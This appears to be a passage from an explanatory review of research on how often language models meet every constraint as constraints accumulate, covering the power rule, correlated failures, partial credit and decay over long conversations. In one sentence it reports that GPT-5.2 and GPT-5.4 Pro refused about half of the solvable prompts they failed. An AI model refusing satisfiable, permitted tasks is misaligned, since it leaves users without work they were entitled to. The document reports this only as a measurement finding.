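| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 98% | 78% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92% | 39% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 19% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 21% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 4% | 5% |

The rule does well here for one that uses a single number for each model. Most of the measured rates are slightly below its predictions. Rounding accounts for some of this gap, since a true rate of 91.5% instead of 92% would lower the prediction for Gemini 1.5 Pro by two points. Differences in difficulty between constraints are probably another reason. When each constraint appeared alone, GPT-4o always supplied a required title but used a given letter the required number of times in only 62% of replies.

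Harada and colleagues also tested predictions that allow for these differences by multiplying separate success rates for each type of constraint. When the rates came from single-constraint prompts, the predictions for ten constraints were off by an average of 34 percentage points across six models, compared with 2 points when the rates came from ten-constraint prompts. The 2-point error makes the method look slightly better than it is, because three of the six models got 4% or fewer of these replies right and almost any sensible prediction would be close to that. But the error was also only 4 points for prompts with five constraints, where most of the models scored much higher.

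Adding constraints therefore lowers full success in two ways. It gives the model more chances to fail, and it makes each constraint harder to meet. GPT-4o met 94% of constraints when there was only one and 85% when there were ten. If it had stayed at 94%, the power rule would predict that it gets 54% of the ten-constraint replies fully right. At 85%, the prediction is 20%, close to the 21% it actually scored. So a little over half of the drop from 94% to 21% came from the extra chances to fail, and the rest came from lower reliability on each constraint. (The split is approximate, since the mix of constraint types also changes somewhat with the load.)

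This second effect makes it risky to extrapolate from prompts with few constraints. Harada and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts full success from the number of constraints alone. Its predictions for prompts with ten constraints were off by an average of 3 points when they fitted it on prompts with up to nine constraints, and by 15 points when they fitted it on prompts with up to five.

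### One constraint that nearly always fails

A result from StyleMBPP, a second benchmark in the study, resembles the 80% and 0% example. The benchmark asks models to solve small Python problems while following up to six coding style rules. With all six in force, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 80% of the rules on average, but only 1% of its programs met all six. The power rule would have predicted 26%.

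One rule, which limits each line of code to 79 characters, caused nearly all of this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it 97% of the time when it was the only rule and 2% of the time alongside the other five. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 99% to 20% on the same rule, and it got 13% of its programs fully right. GPT-4o did not have this problem. It followed 94% of the rules and got 68% of its programs fully right, almost exactly what the power rule predicts.

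Harada and colleagues don't identify why the line limit became so hard to meet. Another rule may be the cause, since it requires the MIT License notice, a standard legal text whose paragraphs run well past 79 characters unless the model breaks them up. If so, a developer could fix most of the problem with one extra sentence in the prompt. It would be wrong to conclude from the 1% that the model can't handle six rules, or from the 80% that it has a modest problem with all of them.

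The share of programs that passed all of a problem's test cases stayed fairly stable as the number of style rules rose. *SciIF* (2026), which adds constraints to scientific problems, likewise reports that nearly all models meet the full set much less often as the number of constraints rises, while the correctness of their answers changes comparatively little.

### Twelve constraints at once

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, by Mariya Vasileva, has the most detailed measurements of how often models meet every constraint as the number of constraints changes. Her benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, tests 15 models on single replies with one to twelve constraints. A model sees all the constraints in one message, so its own mistakes in earlier turns can't affect the results.

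The benchmark has 36 types of constraint. Some are as simple as avoiding a particular word, while others require the model to solve a logic puzzle or write sentences whose first letters spell a word. To build a prompt, a program draws *k* types at random and discards combinations that no reply could satisfy, such as a limit of 50 words with six sentences of at least ten words each. It chooses details like the word count from the same ranges whatever the value of *k*, then shuffles the constraints and adds a topic. One example with four constraints asks for a short essay on renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, contains no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

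Programs made all 369,753 checks. Vasileva aimed for constraints that models in a pilot test met 20% to 80% of the time when given only one, so the scores are far below what the same models would get on everyday requests. The important result is how the scores change with the load. The average difficulty of the constraints, judged by how often models met them alone, didn't differ significantly between loads, so the decline isn't simply due to harder constraints in the longer prompts.

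Two curves summarize the results for all 15 models together:

$$\text{constraints met} = 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1} \qquad \text{replies fully correct} = e^{-0.376k} + 0.003$$

Each added constraint lowers the constraint satisfaction rate by about 8% and the share of turns that meet every constraint by about 31%, both relative to their previous values. Vasileva fitted a curve to the constraint satisfaction rates for one to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

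| Constraints in the prompt | Constraints met (fitted) | Replies fully correct (fitted) | Power rule, using the pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 69.0% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 56.4% | 22.5% | 10.1% |
| 8 | 40.8% | 5.2% | 0.08% |
| 12 | 29.5% | 1.4% | below 0.001% |

With one constraint, the two measures are the same. The measured value is 70.7%, so 72.0% and 69.0% differ only because of the fitting. With eight constraints, the models actually met 40.7% of the constraints and got 5.7% of the replies fully right.

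These averages combine models that perform very differently. GPT-5.5 met 98.4% of constraints when given one and 53.0% when given twelve, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 80.8% to 11.6%. GPT-5.5 first dropped below 50% full success at seven constraints, Claude 4.7 Opus at six and Gemini 3.1 Pro at four. The other twelve models had all done so by three. The rates also depend heavily on the type of constraint and, for some models, on how much text the test allowed them to produce.

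### Are the failures nearly independent?

Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, and that the rate of full success is therefore approximately the product of the individual constraints' success rates. The last column of the table shows that the product of the pooled rates doesn't match the measured rate. 0.407 to the eighth power is about 0.08%, and the measured 5.7% is some 75 times higher.

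The fitted curve for full success falls by roughly the same proportion with each added constraint, which also doesn't fit independent failures. If failures were independent, the proportional drop would get larger each time, because the model would have one more chance to fail and would also be less reliable on all the other constraints.

Part of the discrepancy comes from averaging over models, because the average constraint satisfaction rate of 40.7% doesn't describe the models that produced most of the correct replies. Applying the power rule to each model's own rate at eight constraints, and then averaging the 15 results, gives about 1.5% instead of 0.08%. GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three quarters of that 1.5%. It met 80.2% of constraints at this load, so the power rule predicts that 17% of its turns are fully correct, compared with less than 0.1% for a model that met 40%.

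But the power rule also underestimates how often individual models get a reply fully right. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of constraints when it had six, which gives 40% under the rule, yet at least half of its replies were fully right. The rule gives 33% for Claude 4.7 Opus with five constraints and 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with three, and both also got at least half right. The three models' misses must have been concentrated in fewer replies than if each constraint had failed independently.

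### What a correlation of 0.067 does

The main evidence that constraints fail nearly independently is an analysis of which ones fail together. For 601 pairs of constraint types, Vasileva calculated the phi coefficient, which is 0 if failing one constraint is unrelated to failing the other and 1 if the model always passes both or fails both. The average was 0.067, and just over half of the pairs were between −0.05 and 0.05. The few large values, around 0.5, came from pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For instance, a reply with the wrong number of sentences breaks both an exact sentence count and an acrostic that needs one sentence per letter.

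An average of 0.067 looks negligible, and for two constraints it is. If a model meets each of them with probability *p*, the chance of meeting both is

$$P(\text{both met}) = p^2 + \varphi\,p(1-p)$$

With *p* at 0.407, the correlation raises the chance of meeting both constraints in a pair from 16.6% to 18.2%. The effect is larger for a prompt with eight constraints, because it contains 28 pairs. The beta-binomial model, which Harada and colleagues also tried, can estimate the combined effect of these correlations. It gives each reply its own success rate, which varies just enough to produce the required correlation. With a correlation of 0.067 between every pair, the chance of meeting all eight constraints rises from 0.08% to about 0.5%. Doing the calculation separately for each of the 15 language models raises their average from 1.5% to about 2.7%.

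Half of the 5.7% is still unexplained, and some of that probably comes from differences between prompts. With a single constraint, the models passed 94% of the easiest third of prompts and 44% of the hardest third. Models given five attempts at the same prompt also tended to repeat their failures, which suggests that the prompt is a cause.

Some models also failed in ways that affect many constraints at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the solvable prompts they failed. Others didn't follow an instruction to put the final answer between tags, so the programs scored the whole response, including the model's working. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of its responses. When it produced a clean answer, it tended to meet every constraint. Across all loads, it met 42.1% of constraints and got 39.4% of responses fully right.

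The average phi is a poor measure of failures like these. Vasileva calculated phi separately for each model, which keeps differences between models from distorting it, and then took the median across models for each pair of constraint types. If three of 15 models refuse often, their failures can be strongly correlated without changing the median much. The analysis also uses only prompts with at least four constraints, because two given types rarely appear together in prompts with fewer. Even with four constraints, fewer than 1% of prompts would contain any particular pair.

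Another problem with using phi to rule out interference between constraints is that it measures whether two constraints fail in the same replies, not whether adding one makes the other harder to meet. In StyleMBPP, compliance with the line limit fell from 97% to 2% when other rules were added. Since the limit then failed almost every time, its failures could hardly have correlated with anything. A better test would compare how often models meet a constraint with and without a particular other constraint, keeping the total number the same. Vasileva's first curve already shows that constraints are harder to meet when combined with others, but her phi values can't settle whether this depends on which constraints are added or only on how many.

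### The 26 points of "synergy"

A second comparison in the study seems to show that models meet all of a prompt's constraints more often than independence predicts when there are few constraints, and about as often as it predicts when there are many. For each prompt, Vasileva multiplied the pass rates of its constraints and subtracted the result from the actual rate of full success. The difference, which she calls synergy, shrinks from 26.4 points for one constraint to 1.0 point for twelve.

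When a prompt has only one constraint, though, there are no rates to multiply. The prediction should be how often models meet that constraint alone, and the average difference should be zero. Subtracting 26.4 points from the measured 70.7% leaves a prediction of 44.3%, which is close to 42.8%, the share of constraints that the models met across all loads. The predictions seem to use each constraint's average over all twelve loads, which includes its much worse results in prompts with many constraints. If so, the 26 points only show that models do better with one constraint than they do on average. Vasileva also calls the synergy "a base-rate artifact", and her evidence against a special effort on easy prompts doesn't depend on the synergy being real.

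At heavy loads, the same baseline has the opposite effect and makes the predicted success too high, because it averages over all loads and the models met only 29.2% of constraints when given twelve. Even so, measured success at twelve constraints was 1.4%, more than three times the roughly 0.4% that independence predicted (the measured figure minus the 1.0 point of synergy). The gap is small in percentage points only because both figures are close to zero, so the small gap is weak evidence that the failures had become independent.

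A similar mixing of loads affects the study's overall scores for each model. The overall constraint satisfaction rate pools all constraints, so it gives more weight to the heaviest loads, where models do worst. The overall rate of full success counts each reply once, so the gap between the two rates looks smaller than it should. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 22.4% on both. Vasileva attributes this to missing answer tags, which certainly contributed, but a plain average of the model's constraint rates at the twelve loads is higher, at 27.8%. Llama 3.1 405B's overall scores of 46.4% and 12.4% have the same flaw. The safest comparison is between the two measures at the same load, such as 40.7% and 5.7% at eight constraints.

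### Cliffs and interactions

Some models appear to collapse at a particular number of constraints. In *SciIF*, Qwen3-235B met the full set in a small share of cases with two or three constraints and in none with four or more. The power rule could explain this result even if the model has no fixed limit on how many constraints it can track. A model that meets each constraint 40% of the time would meet two together 16% of the time and four together less than 3% of the time. With few test items, a rate that low can easily be measured as zero. *SciIF* has fewer items with higher numbers of constraints and mentions small samples as one possible cause of such irregular curves.

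Other evidence suggests that some constraints do affect each other. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 4,000 prompts for marketing emails, product reviews and other business texts, with up to 20 constraints from a list of 21. The researchers measured how often the models met each pair of constraints together, and report that some constraints reinforce each other while others conflict.

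This is unsurprising given how their benchmark differs from Constraint Saturation Evaluation. With 20 constraints from a list of 21, almost everything on the list appears at once, including some constraints that are awkward to combine. One requires the whole response to be in JSON, a strict data format, and another requires a special marker at the very beginning of the text. Vasileva's program discards combinations that can't work, and Harada and colleagues chose compatible constraints, which may partly explain the near-independence. Users don't check their instructions for conflicts, so real conversations could have more interference than either benchmark measured.

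Purpura and colleagues use "prompt-level accuracy" to mean the average share of constraints that each reply met, which is a constraint satisfaction rate. It therefore can't measure the gap between meeting most constraints and meeting all of them. In IFEval, the same term counts only replies that meet every constraint.

### Back to conversations

Most of this evidence comes from single prompts, but the same arithmetic applies when the constraints arrive over several turns. Harada and colleagues also ran a version of each benchmark in which the user adds constraints turn by turn, and performance again fell as the number of constraints grew.

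Xu and colleagues ran a larger test, in which conversations spread one to three program-checked constraints over four to ten user turns and only the final reply was scored. With three constraints, most of the 14 models kept about a third of the success rate they had with one, whether that rate was 16% or 41%. Under the power rule, which assumes that constraints are met independently, a model at 41% should keep only about 17% of its single-constraint rate, because it has to meet two more constraints at 41% each, and a model at 16% should keep less than 3%. Every model in the study did better than this rule predicts, by 3.0 percentage points at two constraints and 6.0 at three.

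Xu and colleagues attribute the excess to shared difficulty, meaning that some tasks make all their constraints easier or harder to meet. The way they selected tasks may have added to the excess. They kept a task only if a strong model met every constraint in at least one of eight attempts. A task with three constraints is more likely to fail this filter than a task with one, so the three-constraint tasks that passed may contain easier constraints or constraints that work well together.

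The *SysBench* results show the same pattern. Turns in that benchmark have an average of 2.38 constraints. Given that average and GPT-4o's constraint satisfaction rate, the power rule predicts that the model would get about 72% of turns fully correct, and it got 76.4%. For Qwen2 7B, the prediction is 17% and the result was 26.9%. *SysBench* turns vary in both difficulty and number of constraints, and either kind of variation would raise full-turn success above a prediction based on averages.

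## Which constraints are missed when a reply meets most of them?

Suppose a museum curator asks a model for a label about a statue of a horse. The label must have exactly 50 words and five sentences, use British spelling, contain "bronze" exactly three times, and have no exclamation marks. A draft that meets any four of these five constraints scores 80%, but some misses matter much more than others.

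If a draft has 48 words, the curator can fix it by adding two. If it uses "bronze" four times, and so did the six drafts before it, the model has trouble with that constraint and another attempt probably won't help. If "colour" has become "color" ten turns after the curator asked for British spelling, the model has stopped following an instruction it used to follow. If the curator also wants the first letters of the sentences to spell HORSE, a sixth sentence breaks both the sentence limit and the acrostic.

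A pass rate for each type of constraint can't distinguish these cases. It helps to know how close the failed replies came to meeting every constraint and which constraints failed together. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* recorded both in its test of single replies, Constraint Saturation Evaluation.

### Near misses

Each of Vasileva's checks gives both a pass or fail and a score between 0 and 1. A reply with 48 words instead of 50 fails but scores about 0.96. For each type of constraint, she subtracted the pass rate from the average score. A large difference means many failed replies received substantial partial credit.

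The gap between average score and pass rate was largest for the rule against repeating any word. Replies scored 78.6% on average but passed only 28.4% of the time, a gap of 50.2 points. The gaps were almost as large for keeping every word within a range of lengths (50.1 points) and for avoiding a given letter (48.6). The gap was only 2.1 points for including required words and 0.2 for describing a scene in JSON, because replies nearly always got those two either completely right or completely wrong.

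Vasileva interprets a large gap as a sign that the model understood the constraint but couldn't keep to it. That makes sense for a reply with 48 words, but it is less convincing for the forbidden letter. The banned letters came from the middle of the frequency table, and none makes up much more than 7% of English text. So if the score is the share of acceptable letters, a reply that ignored the ban would still get over 90%.

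Partial scores for different constraints aren't comparable either. One prompt asked for seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus wrote sentences of 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9 words. Two of the three pairs were off by one word, so the reply scored 0.33. A 50-word text that is two words short scores 0.96. Llama 3.1 405B passed by copying its first three sentences in reverse order at the end, which the rule as written allows, but most users would prefer Claude's failed reply.

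Some replies miss a requested word count by a wide margin. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compared several ways of asking for the same number of words. When the request told models what to exclude, 9.3% of replies had two words or fewer, compared with 0.5% when it was worded positively. Two other wordings mostly produced replies that were too short, so a developer who consistently gets short replies should try rephrasing the request before concluding that the model counts badly.

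### Why constraints on the whole reply fail first

Structural constraints, such as exact numbers of words, sentences or paragraphs, lose about 7.3% of their original pass rate with each constraint added to the prompt. Lexical constraints, which concern particular words or letters, lose about 3.6%. In a prompt with six constraints, a typical structural constraint therefore loses over a third of the pass rate it had alone, and a typical lexical one loses less than a fifth.

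Vasileva's explanation is that some constraints require the model to keep track of something throughout the reply. A ban on repeated words applies to every word, so one repeat breaks it, whereas a mandatory word only has to appear once. The power rule for several constraints therefore also applies across the words of a reply that must avoid repeats. If each word in a 60-word reply has a 1% chance of being a repeat, the reply passes about 55% of the time. If other constraints limit the choice of words and raise that chance to 2%, it passes only 30% of the time. Limiting the choice of words in this way hardly affects whether the model includes a mandatory word.

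The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. Constraints with larger partial-credit gaps declined faster (a correlation of −0.58), but so did constraints that models found hard on their own, and that correlation was almost as strong (0.57). Only three of the 36 types kept more than 80% of their original pass rate in prompts with eight or more constraints. One was a forbidden word, as expected. The other two, a forbidden letter and a ban on repeating any two-word sequence, were exceptions because they apply to the whole reply.

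Vasileva suggests that whether a model avoids the forbidden letter may depend on the vocabulary it starts with. In about 71% of the failures where the model had actually tried to write the text, the letter first appeared in the first fifth of the reply. Models mostly either used the letter almost immediately or avoided it to the end. She doesn't offer a similar explanation for the two-word sequences.

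Exact counts are also harder for some models than others. Mao and Chen (2026), in *IFHierBench*, tested seven models on single prompts and used programs to check the replies. Together, the models met 53.5% of exact character counts, 67.3% of exact word counts and 81.4% of exact sentence counts, so counting gets harder as the units get smaller. GPT-5.5, at high reasoning effort, met 90.1%, 96.7% and 98.3% respectively. Mao and Chen suggest that models have had less practice with character counts because IFEval, which many developers train towards, doesn't check them.

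### One error, several failures

Three pairs of constraints failed together most often in Vasileva's test:

| Pair | What both depend on | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A table and a bullet list | Format of the document | 0.52 |
| An acrostic and an exact sentence count | Number of sentences | 0.50 |
| Integers with a given sum and a set number of distinct numbers | Numbers in the text | 0.49 |

Constraints that only look similar, such as a forbidden letter and a forbidden word, didn't tend to fail together. Of the 36 constraint types, 14 depend on how the reply is divided into sentences, which makes this the most common shared feature. A developer who sees several of these 14 fail at once can start by checking the number of sentences.

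An error in the overall structure can make several constraints fail at once. Mao and Chen's prompts put constraints inside other constraints. For example, a prompt might ask for a JSON object with a headline of at most 60 characters and three bullet points of at most 15 words each. If the reply isn't valid JSON, the checker can't find the headline or the bullets, so the constraints on them fail too.

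Ranking DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Flash by constraints met would put DeepSeek-R1 first, though it is the less useful of the two. It met 37.7% of all constraints but got only 15.5% of replies fully right, because its errors were scattered across replies. Gemini 3 Flash met 24.1% of constraints but got 33.2% of replies fully right. It often met every constraint in a reply, but when it failed, it tended to get the outer structure wrong and so fail every constraint inside it.

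A wrong choice early in the task can have the same effect. In *VCIFBench* (2026), which tests instructions about videos, some prompts tell the model to follow one of several branches depending on the content. If the model follows the wrong branch, it often fails the later constraints as well.

### When the constraints can't all be met

Users sometimes give contradictory instructions without noticing. To find out which instructions models drop, Vasileva wrote 444 prompts that no reply could satisfy, such as one that bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone".

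When a required word contained a banned letter, models included the word in 73 to 100% of replies and avoided the letter in 0 to 7%. When one constraint banned digits and another required numbers written as digits, models followed the ban in 84 to 91% of replies and met the requirement in at most 4%. When one constraint required sentences to alternate between short and long and another required them to grow steadily longer or shorter, models met the first in 56% of replies and the second in 7%.

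Vasileva describes the first result as a preference for including over avoiding, and the second as a preference for prohibitions over requirements. These preferences conflict, but a simpler explanation covers both results. Models tend to meet a constraint when it takes one action or when ordinary prose already satisfies it. For example, most short essays contain no digits, but hardly any avoid the letter "e".

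She also suggests that models keep following a constraint once they have worked on meeting it. In one case, the prompt banned the letter "r" and asked the model to put in order animals whose names all contained an "r". The model ordered the animals correctly in 33% of replies and avoided the letter in 7%. But this result comes from three prompts, and about 60% of the replies met neither constraint. A ban on "r" is also very easy to break by accident, even in a refusal that explains why the task is impossible.

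The results are clearer for prompts with many constraints that couldn't all be met at once. Replies avoided a forbidden word 90 to 100% of the time, but met exact word counts only 2 to 7% of the time and exact character counts 0 to 7% of the time. The constraints that models dropped were also the hardest for them in prompts where every constraint could be met.

### Do conversations and coding tasks show the same pattern?

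The EvolIF benchmark tests constraints in long conversations instead of single replies. Jia and colleagues report how often ten models from 2025 met each of the benchmark's 12 groups of constraints.

| Constraint group | Average | Weakest to strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden words | 88.9% | 79.9–99.2% |
| Style, such as formal or informal | 85.1% | 79.3–89.2% |
| Emotion | 84.6% | 71.0–94.2% |
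| Punctuation to include or avoid | 83.0% | 66.5–94.7% |
| How the reply begins | 78.3% | 67.2–88.6% |
| How the reply ends | 77.5% | 60.4–90.7% |
| Exact number of bullet points | 75.5% | 49.4–86.5% |
| Format, such as JSON or HTML | 75.3% | 55.3–88.6% |
| Suitable for the reader's age | 75.2% | 60.9–82.3% |
| Length | 65.9% | 56.1–80.4% |
| Upper or lower case | 58.9% | 42.5–77.7% |
| Keywords an exact number of times | 35.6% | 9.3–90.7% |

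The order of difficulty is much like Vasileva's. Leaving out a word is easiest, and exact amounts and rules that apply to every letter are hardest. The average for forbidden words is nearly the same as the 89.7% in her test, although the models and tasks were different. Bullet points are easier to count than words, probably because there are fewer of them and each starts on its own line.

The bottom row shows that an average can be a poor guide to a particular model. GPT-5 got the number of keywords right 90.7% of the time and Grok 4 Fast 9.3%. Seven of the ten models were below 30%. Any conversation with such a constraint is therefore likely to go badly for Grok 4 Fast. GPT-5's weakest group was upper and lower case, at 72.1%.

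Coding agents, which write and edit files over many steps, have to follow very different instructions. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorted its instructions into 18 categories and tested 11 models in multi-turn software projects. Rules about quantities, such as exactly four comment lines in every code file, were again among the hardest to follow. So were rules about the order and coordination of the agent's steps, and about naming and programming style across the whole project. Agents almost always got file encodings and file paths right. They had more trouble when a user replaced a constraint than when the user added one.

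In all three benchmarks, models did worst on constraints that depend on an exact amount or on many parts of the output at once. For example, one badly named function breaks a software project's naming convention, just as one repeated word breaks a ban on repeated words. Constraints that a model can meet in one place, such as a file path or a required word, were much easier.

Some of the easy constraints may also be easy because models would have met them anyway. Most tools save files in the common UTF-8 encoding by default, so an agent can obey a rule requiring it without having read the rule. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested for this by running coding tasks without a given rule to see what models did by default. All 12 models they evaluated did worse on rules that went against the default than on rules overall, by an average of 5.8 points. The difference was 13.1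 points among rules that programs could check without an LLM judge.

*Harness-IF* also complicates the finding about quantities. The agents it tested met 82.6% of quantitative limits but only 70.9% of rules about controlling their output. This may disagree with Wen and colleagues' result partly because a limit such as "at most 300 lines" leaves room for error, while an exact number does not. But Wen and colleagues' quantity constraints also include ranges, so this can't be the whole explanation. The *Harness-IF* figures also depend heavily on which model is the judge. When Huang and colleagues used a different one, the two judges agreed on only 62.1% of a sample of verdicts.

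### What partial credit is good for

Partial credit shows developers which failures might be easy to fix. If most failed replies are two or three words too long, a short editing step or a slightly looser limit may be enough. If a constraint has almost no near misses, as with Vasileva's JSON scenes, the developer has to find out why the model sometimes fails to produce the structure at all.

Near misses can also reveal faulty checks. Vasileva had Claude Opus 4.6 re-examine samples of failed replies that had scored at least 0.8. Among those marked as breaking a rule about the order or length of sentences, 33 to 59% had actually followed it. The checking program had counted tables and lists as sentences, an error she corrected before calculating the final results.

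The same scores can mislead someone who relies on the replies. A menu with nine nut-free dishes and one with almonds might score 0.9, but it is dangerous for a guest with a nut allergy. Such failures are easy to miss in an average. Llama 3.1 405B received 74.6% in partial credit on Vasileva's solvable prompts but got only 12.4% of them fully right.

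## Do replies get worse because the conversation is long or because requirements pile up?

Replies get worse for both reasons, but at different conversation lengths. In conversations of up to about ten turns, the number of active constraints explains most of the drop in how often a reply meets all of them. Over fifty turns, many models also get worse at following a single constraint that never changes. This second effect varies greatly between models, and the evidence on the stronger 2026 models comes mainly from small tests.

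The two causes are hard to separate because many tests add constraints as the conversation goes on. Under the power rule, full-turn success should fall in such a test even if no constraint becomes harder to meet, so a falling curve doesn't by itself show that longer conversations make replies worse.

### Early tests that changed both at once

*Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models on 4,501 three-turn conversations in eight languages. The first turn is a prompt from IFEval. Each of the next two turns adds a constraint while the earlier ones still apply, and the model continues from its own replies. Every model did worse with each turn. For example, the score of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 0.877 in turn 1 to 0.783 in turn 2 and 0.707 in turn 3.

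Each of these scores is an average of four accuracies. Two are strict and loose measures of the share of individual constraints the model meets. The other two, again strict and loose, measure the share of conversations in which it meets every constraint so far. As constraints accumulate, the second pair falls even if the first pair doesn't change.

To isolate the effect of accumulating constraints, suppose a model meets each constraint 90% of the time at every turn, with independent misses. Half of its conversations start with one constraint and half with two.

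| Turn | o1-preview | Imaginary model that never gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.877 | 0.878 |
| 2 | 0.783 | 0.835 |
| 3 | 0.707 | 0.796 |

The imaginary model loses about 8 points, nearly half of the 17 that o1-preview loses. The rest could come from the extra turns, the difficulty of combining constraints, or harder constraints in the later turns.

The accumulation of requirements also can't explain why some models fell much faster than others. Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 72B scored similarly in turn 1, at 0.854 and 0.837. By the same arithmetic, they should have been two or three points apart in turn 3, but they were almost ten points apart, at 0.707 and 0.609.

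He and colleagues asked whether the fall came from multiplied errors or from the added difficulty of more turns and constraints. They first calculated a forgetting ratio, the share of constraints that a model met in one turn and missed in a later one. Stronger models generally had lower ratios, and most models forgot more between turns 1 and 2 than between turns 2 and 3. But the ratio doesn't settle the question, because every new turn also added a constraint. Even the imaginary model above would "forget" 10% of its constraints each turn, because it misses 10% of everything.

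*MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used longer chats about images, with up to 20 turns and up to six standing instructions. The average share of instructions that three models followed fell from 81% in turn 1 to 64% in turn 20. This measure gives partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have caused the fall, but the growing number of instructions might have. A program added instructions at random, at a rate that takes nearly 15 turns on average to reach all six, so the number of instructions rose along with the number of turns for most of the chat. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed 68% of instructions when there was one and 40% when there were six.

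In an extra experiment, Epstein and colleagues repeated all the instructions at the end of the input. This kept the number of constraints the same and made the transcript slightly longer, yet the three models' rates rose by 20 to 27 points. So the number of instructions can't have been the only problem for these 2024 models, which also had trouble using instructions scattered through a long transcript.

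### Fifty turns with the number of constraints held constant

SEQUOR, a benchmark published by Canaverde and colleagues in May 2026, is much better suited to separating the causes. It has 200 simulated users, each with 50 questions that don't depend on earlier answers. Every version of the test uses the same questions and changes only the constraints. Each of the eleven models tested continued from its own replies, and the simulated user never commented on a mistake. Ten of the models were open-weight (anyone can download them), and the other was Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

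The score is full-turn success at each turn. There are seven versions, or regimes. Constraints accumulate in two and replace each other in another two. The table shows five of the seven regimes.

| Regime | Active constraints | Average fall from turn 1 to turn 50 | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One throughout | 26.1 points | 10.5 points |
| Tuples | Three throughout | 37.5 points | 24.4 points |
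| Add 10 | One at first, a second from turn 11, a third from turn 21 | 65.4 points | 40.0 points |
| Replace 10 | One at a time, with a new one every ten turns | 22.7 points | 11.5 points |
| Everything | A random mix of additions and replacements | 27.2 points | 9.0 points |

The fall averaged 63 points across the two accumulating regimes, Add 5 and Add 10. The falls are in percentage points, although Canaverde and colleagues write them with a percent sign. A fall of 26 points from 90%, for instance, is a relative loss of 29%.

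The abstract can also mislead readers about the typical result. The drops it reports, of more than 11%, 40% and 9%, match those of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model overall, not the averages across models. With a single constraint, the average drop was about two and a half times Gemini's.

The Single regime provides the cleanest evidence that performance declines even when constraints don't accumulate. Models have the same single constraint in turn 50 as in turn 1, so full-turn success is identical to the constraint satisfaction rate, and failures on separate constraints can't compound. All 11 models still scored lower at the end than at the start.

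How far a model's score fell had little to do with its size. Qwen3-4B, one of the smallest models, lost 12.5 points, while Llama 3.3 70B lost 30 and GPT-oss-120B lost 35.5. GLM-4.7-Flash lost the least, at 4.5 points, and Gemma 3 4B lost the most, at 54.5. GLM-4.7-Flash's loss is a net change of only nine conversations out of 200, so it may not have decayed at all. A small drop doesn't mean a model follows instructions well. In the Everything regime, only Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-235B stayed above 70% throughout.

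One possible objection is that some models could no longer see the constraint. Most of the tested models can read between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens (pieces of words). When a conversation exceeded a model's limit, Canaverde and colleagues kept only the most recent part, so the instruction from turn 1 would be among the first text cut. GPT-oss-120B was the most exposed, since its conversations in the Single regime averaged 95,000 tokens and varied widely in length.

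Conversation length can't be the main cause. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell the most, even though its conversations averaged only 27,000 tokens. In the Everything regime, average accuracy fell by 27 points even though no active constraint was more than 15 turns old.

### Why three constraints fall faster than one

The larger falls with three constraints don't necessarily mean that performance on each constraint decays faster when there are others to meet. Suppose a model's chance of meeting any one constraint drops from 90% to 64% over the conversation, a fall of 26 points. If misses are independent, its chance of meeting all three drops from 73% to 26%, a fall of 47 points. The actual fall in the Tuples regime was smaller, at 38 points.

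The same numbers come close to the average drop of 63 points measured when constraints accumulate. A model that starts at 90% with one constraint and ends at 26% with three loses 64 points. Much of the difference between the 38-point and 63-point drops therefore comes from accuracy in turn 1, which is already lower when all three constraints are present from the start and so has less room to fall.

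Canaverde and colleagues conclude that models struggle more when constraints arrive one at a time than when they arrive together. The level of accuracy is better evidence for this than the size of the fall. Once the user had added a third constraint, at turn 11 or turn 21, the accumulating conversations had the lowest accuracy of any regime, including the Tuples conversations, which also had three active constraints at that turn. How the constraints arrive does seem to matter, but by much less than a comparison of 63 with 38 suggests.

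Models may have difficulty retaining the earlier constraints or combining them with the new one. The new constraint could also be the problem. A constraint that arrives at turn 21 follows twenty replies that the model wrote without it, and all of them are still in the transcript. Separate pass rates for the old and new constraints would help to decide between these explanations.

### What happens when the user starts afresh

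In the Replace regimes, the user cancels the old constraint every five or ten turns and sets a new one. Average accuracy returns to about its turn-1 level after each replacement, even at turn 41. Models can evidently still follow a new instruction late in a long conversation, but they get worse at following it as it gets older.

The age of a constraint doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy either. At turn 50 of the Replace 10 regime, the current constraint is only nine turns old, yet average accuracy is 22.7 points lower than in turn 1. In the Single regime, where the constraint is 49 turns old by then, the drop is only slightly larger, at 26.1 points.

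Canaverde and colleagues also note that accuracy often falls more steeply after a replacement than after turn 1. The cause could be the length of the transcript or the replies the model wrote under the cancelled constraints, which are now examples of what the user no longer wants. SEQUOR can't distinguish between these explanations because every late constraint in these regimes follows several cancelled ones.

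### Ten turns with different numbers of constraints

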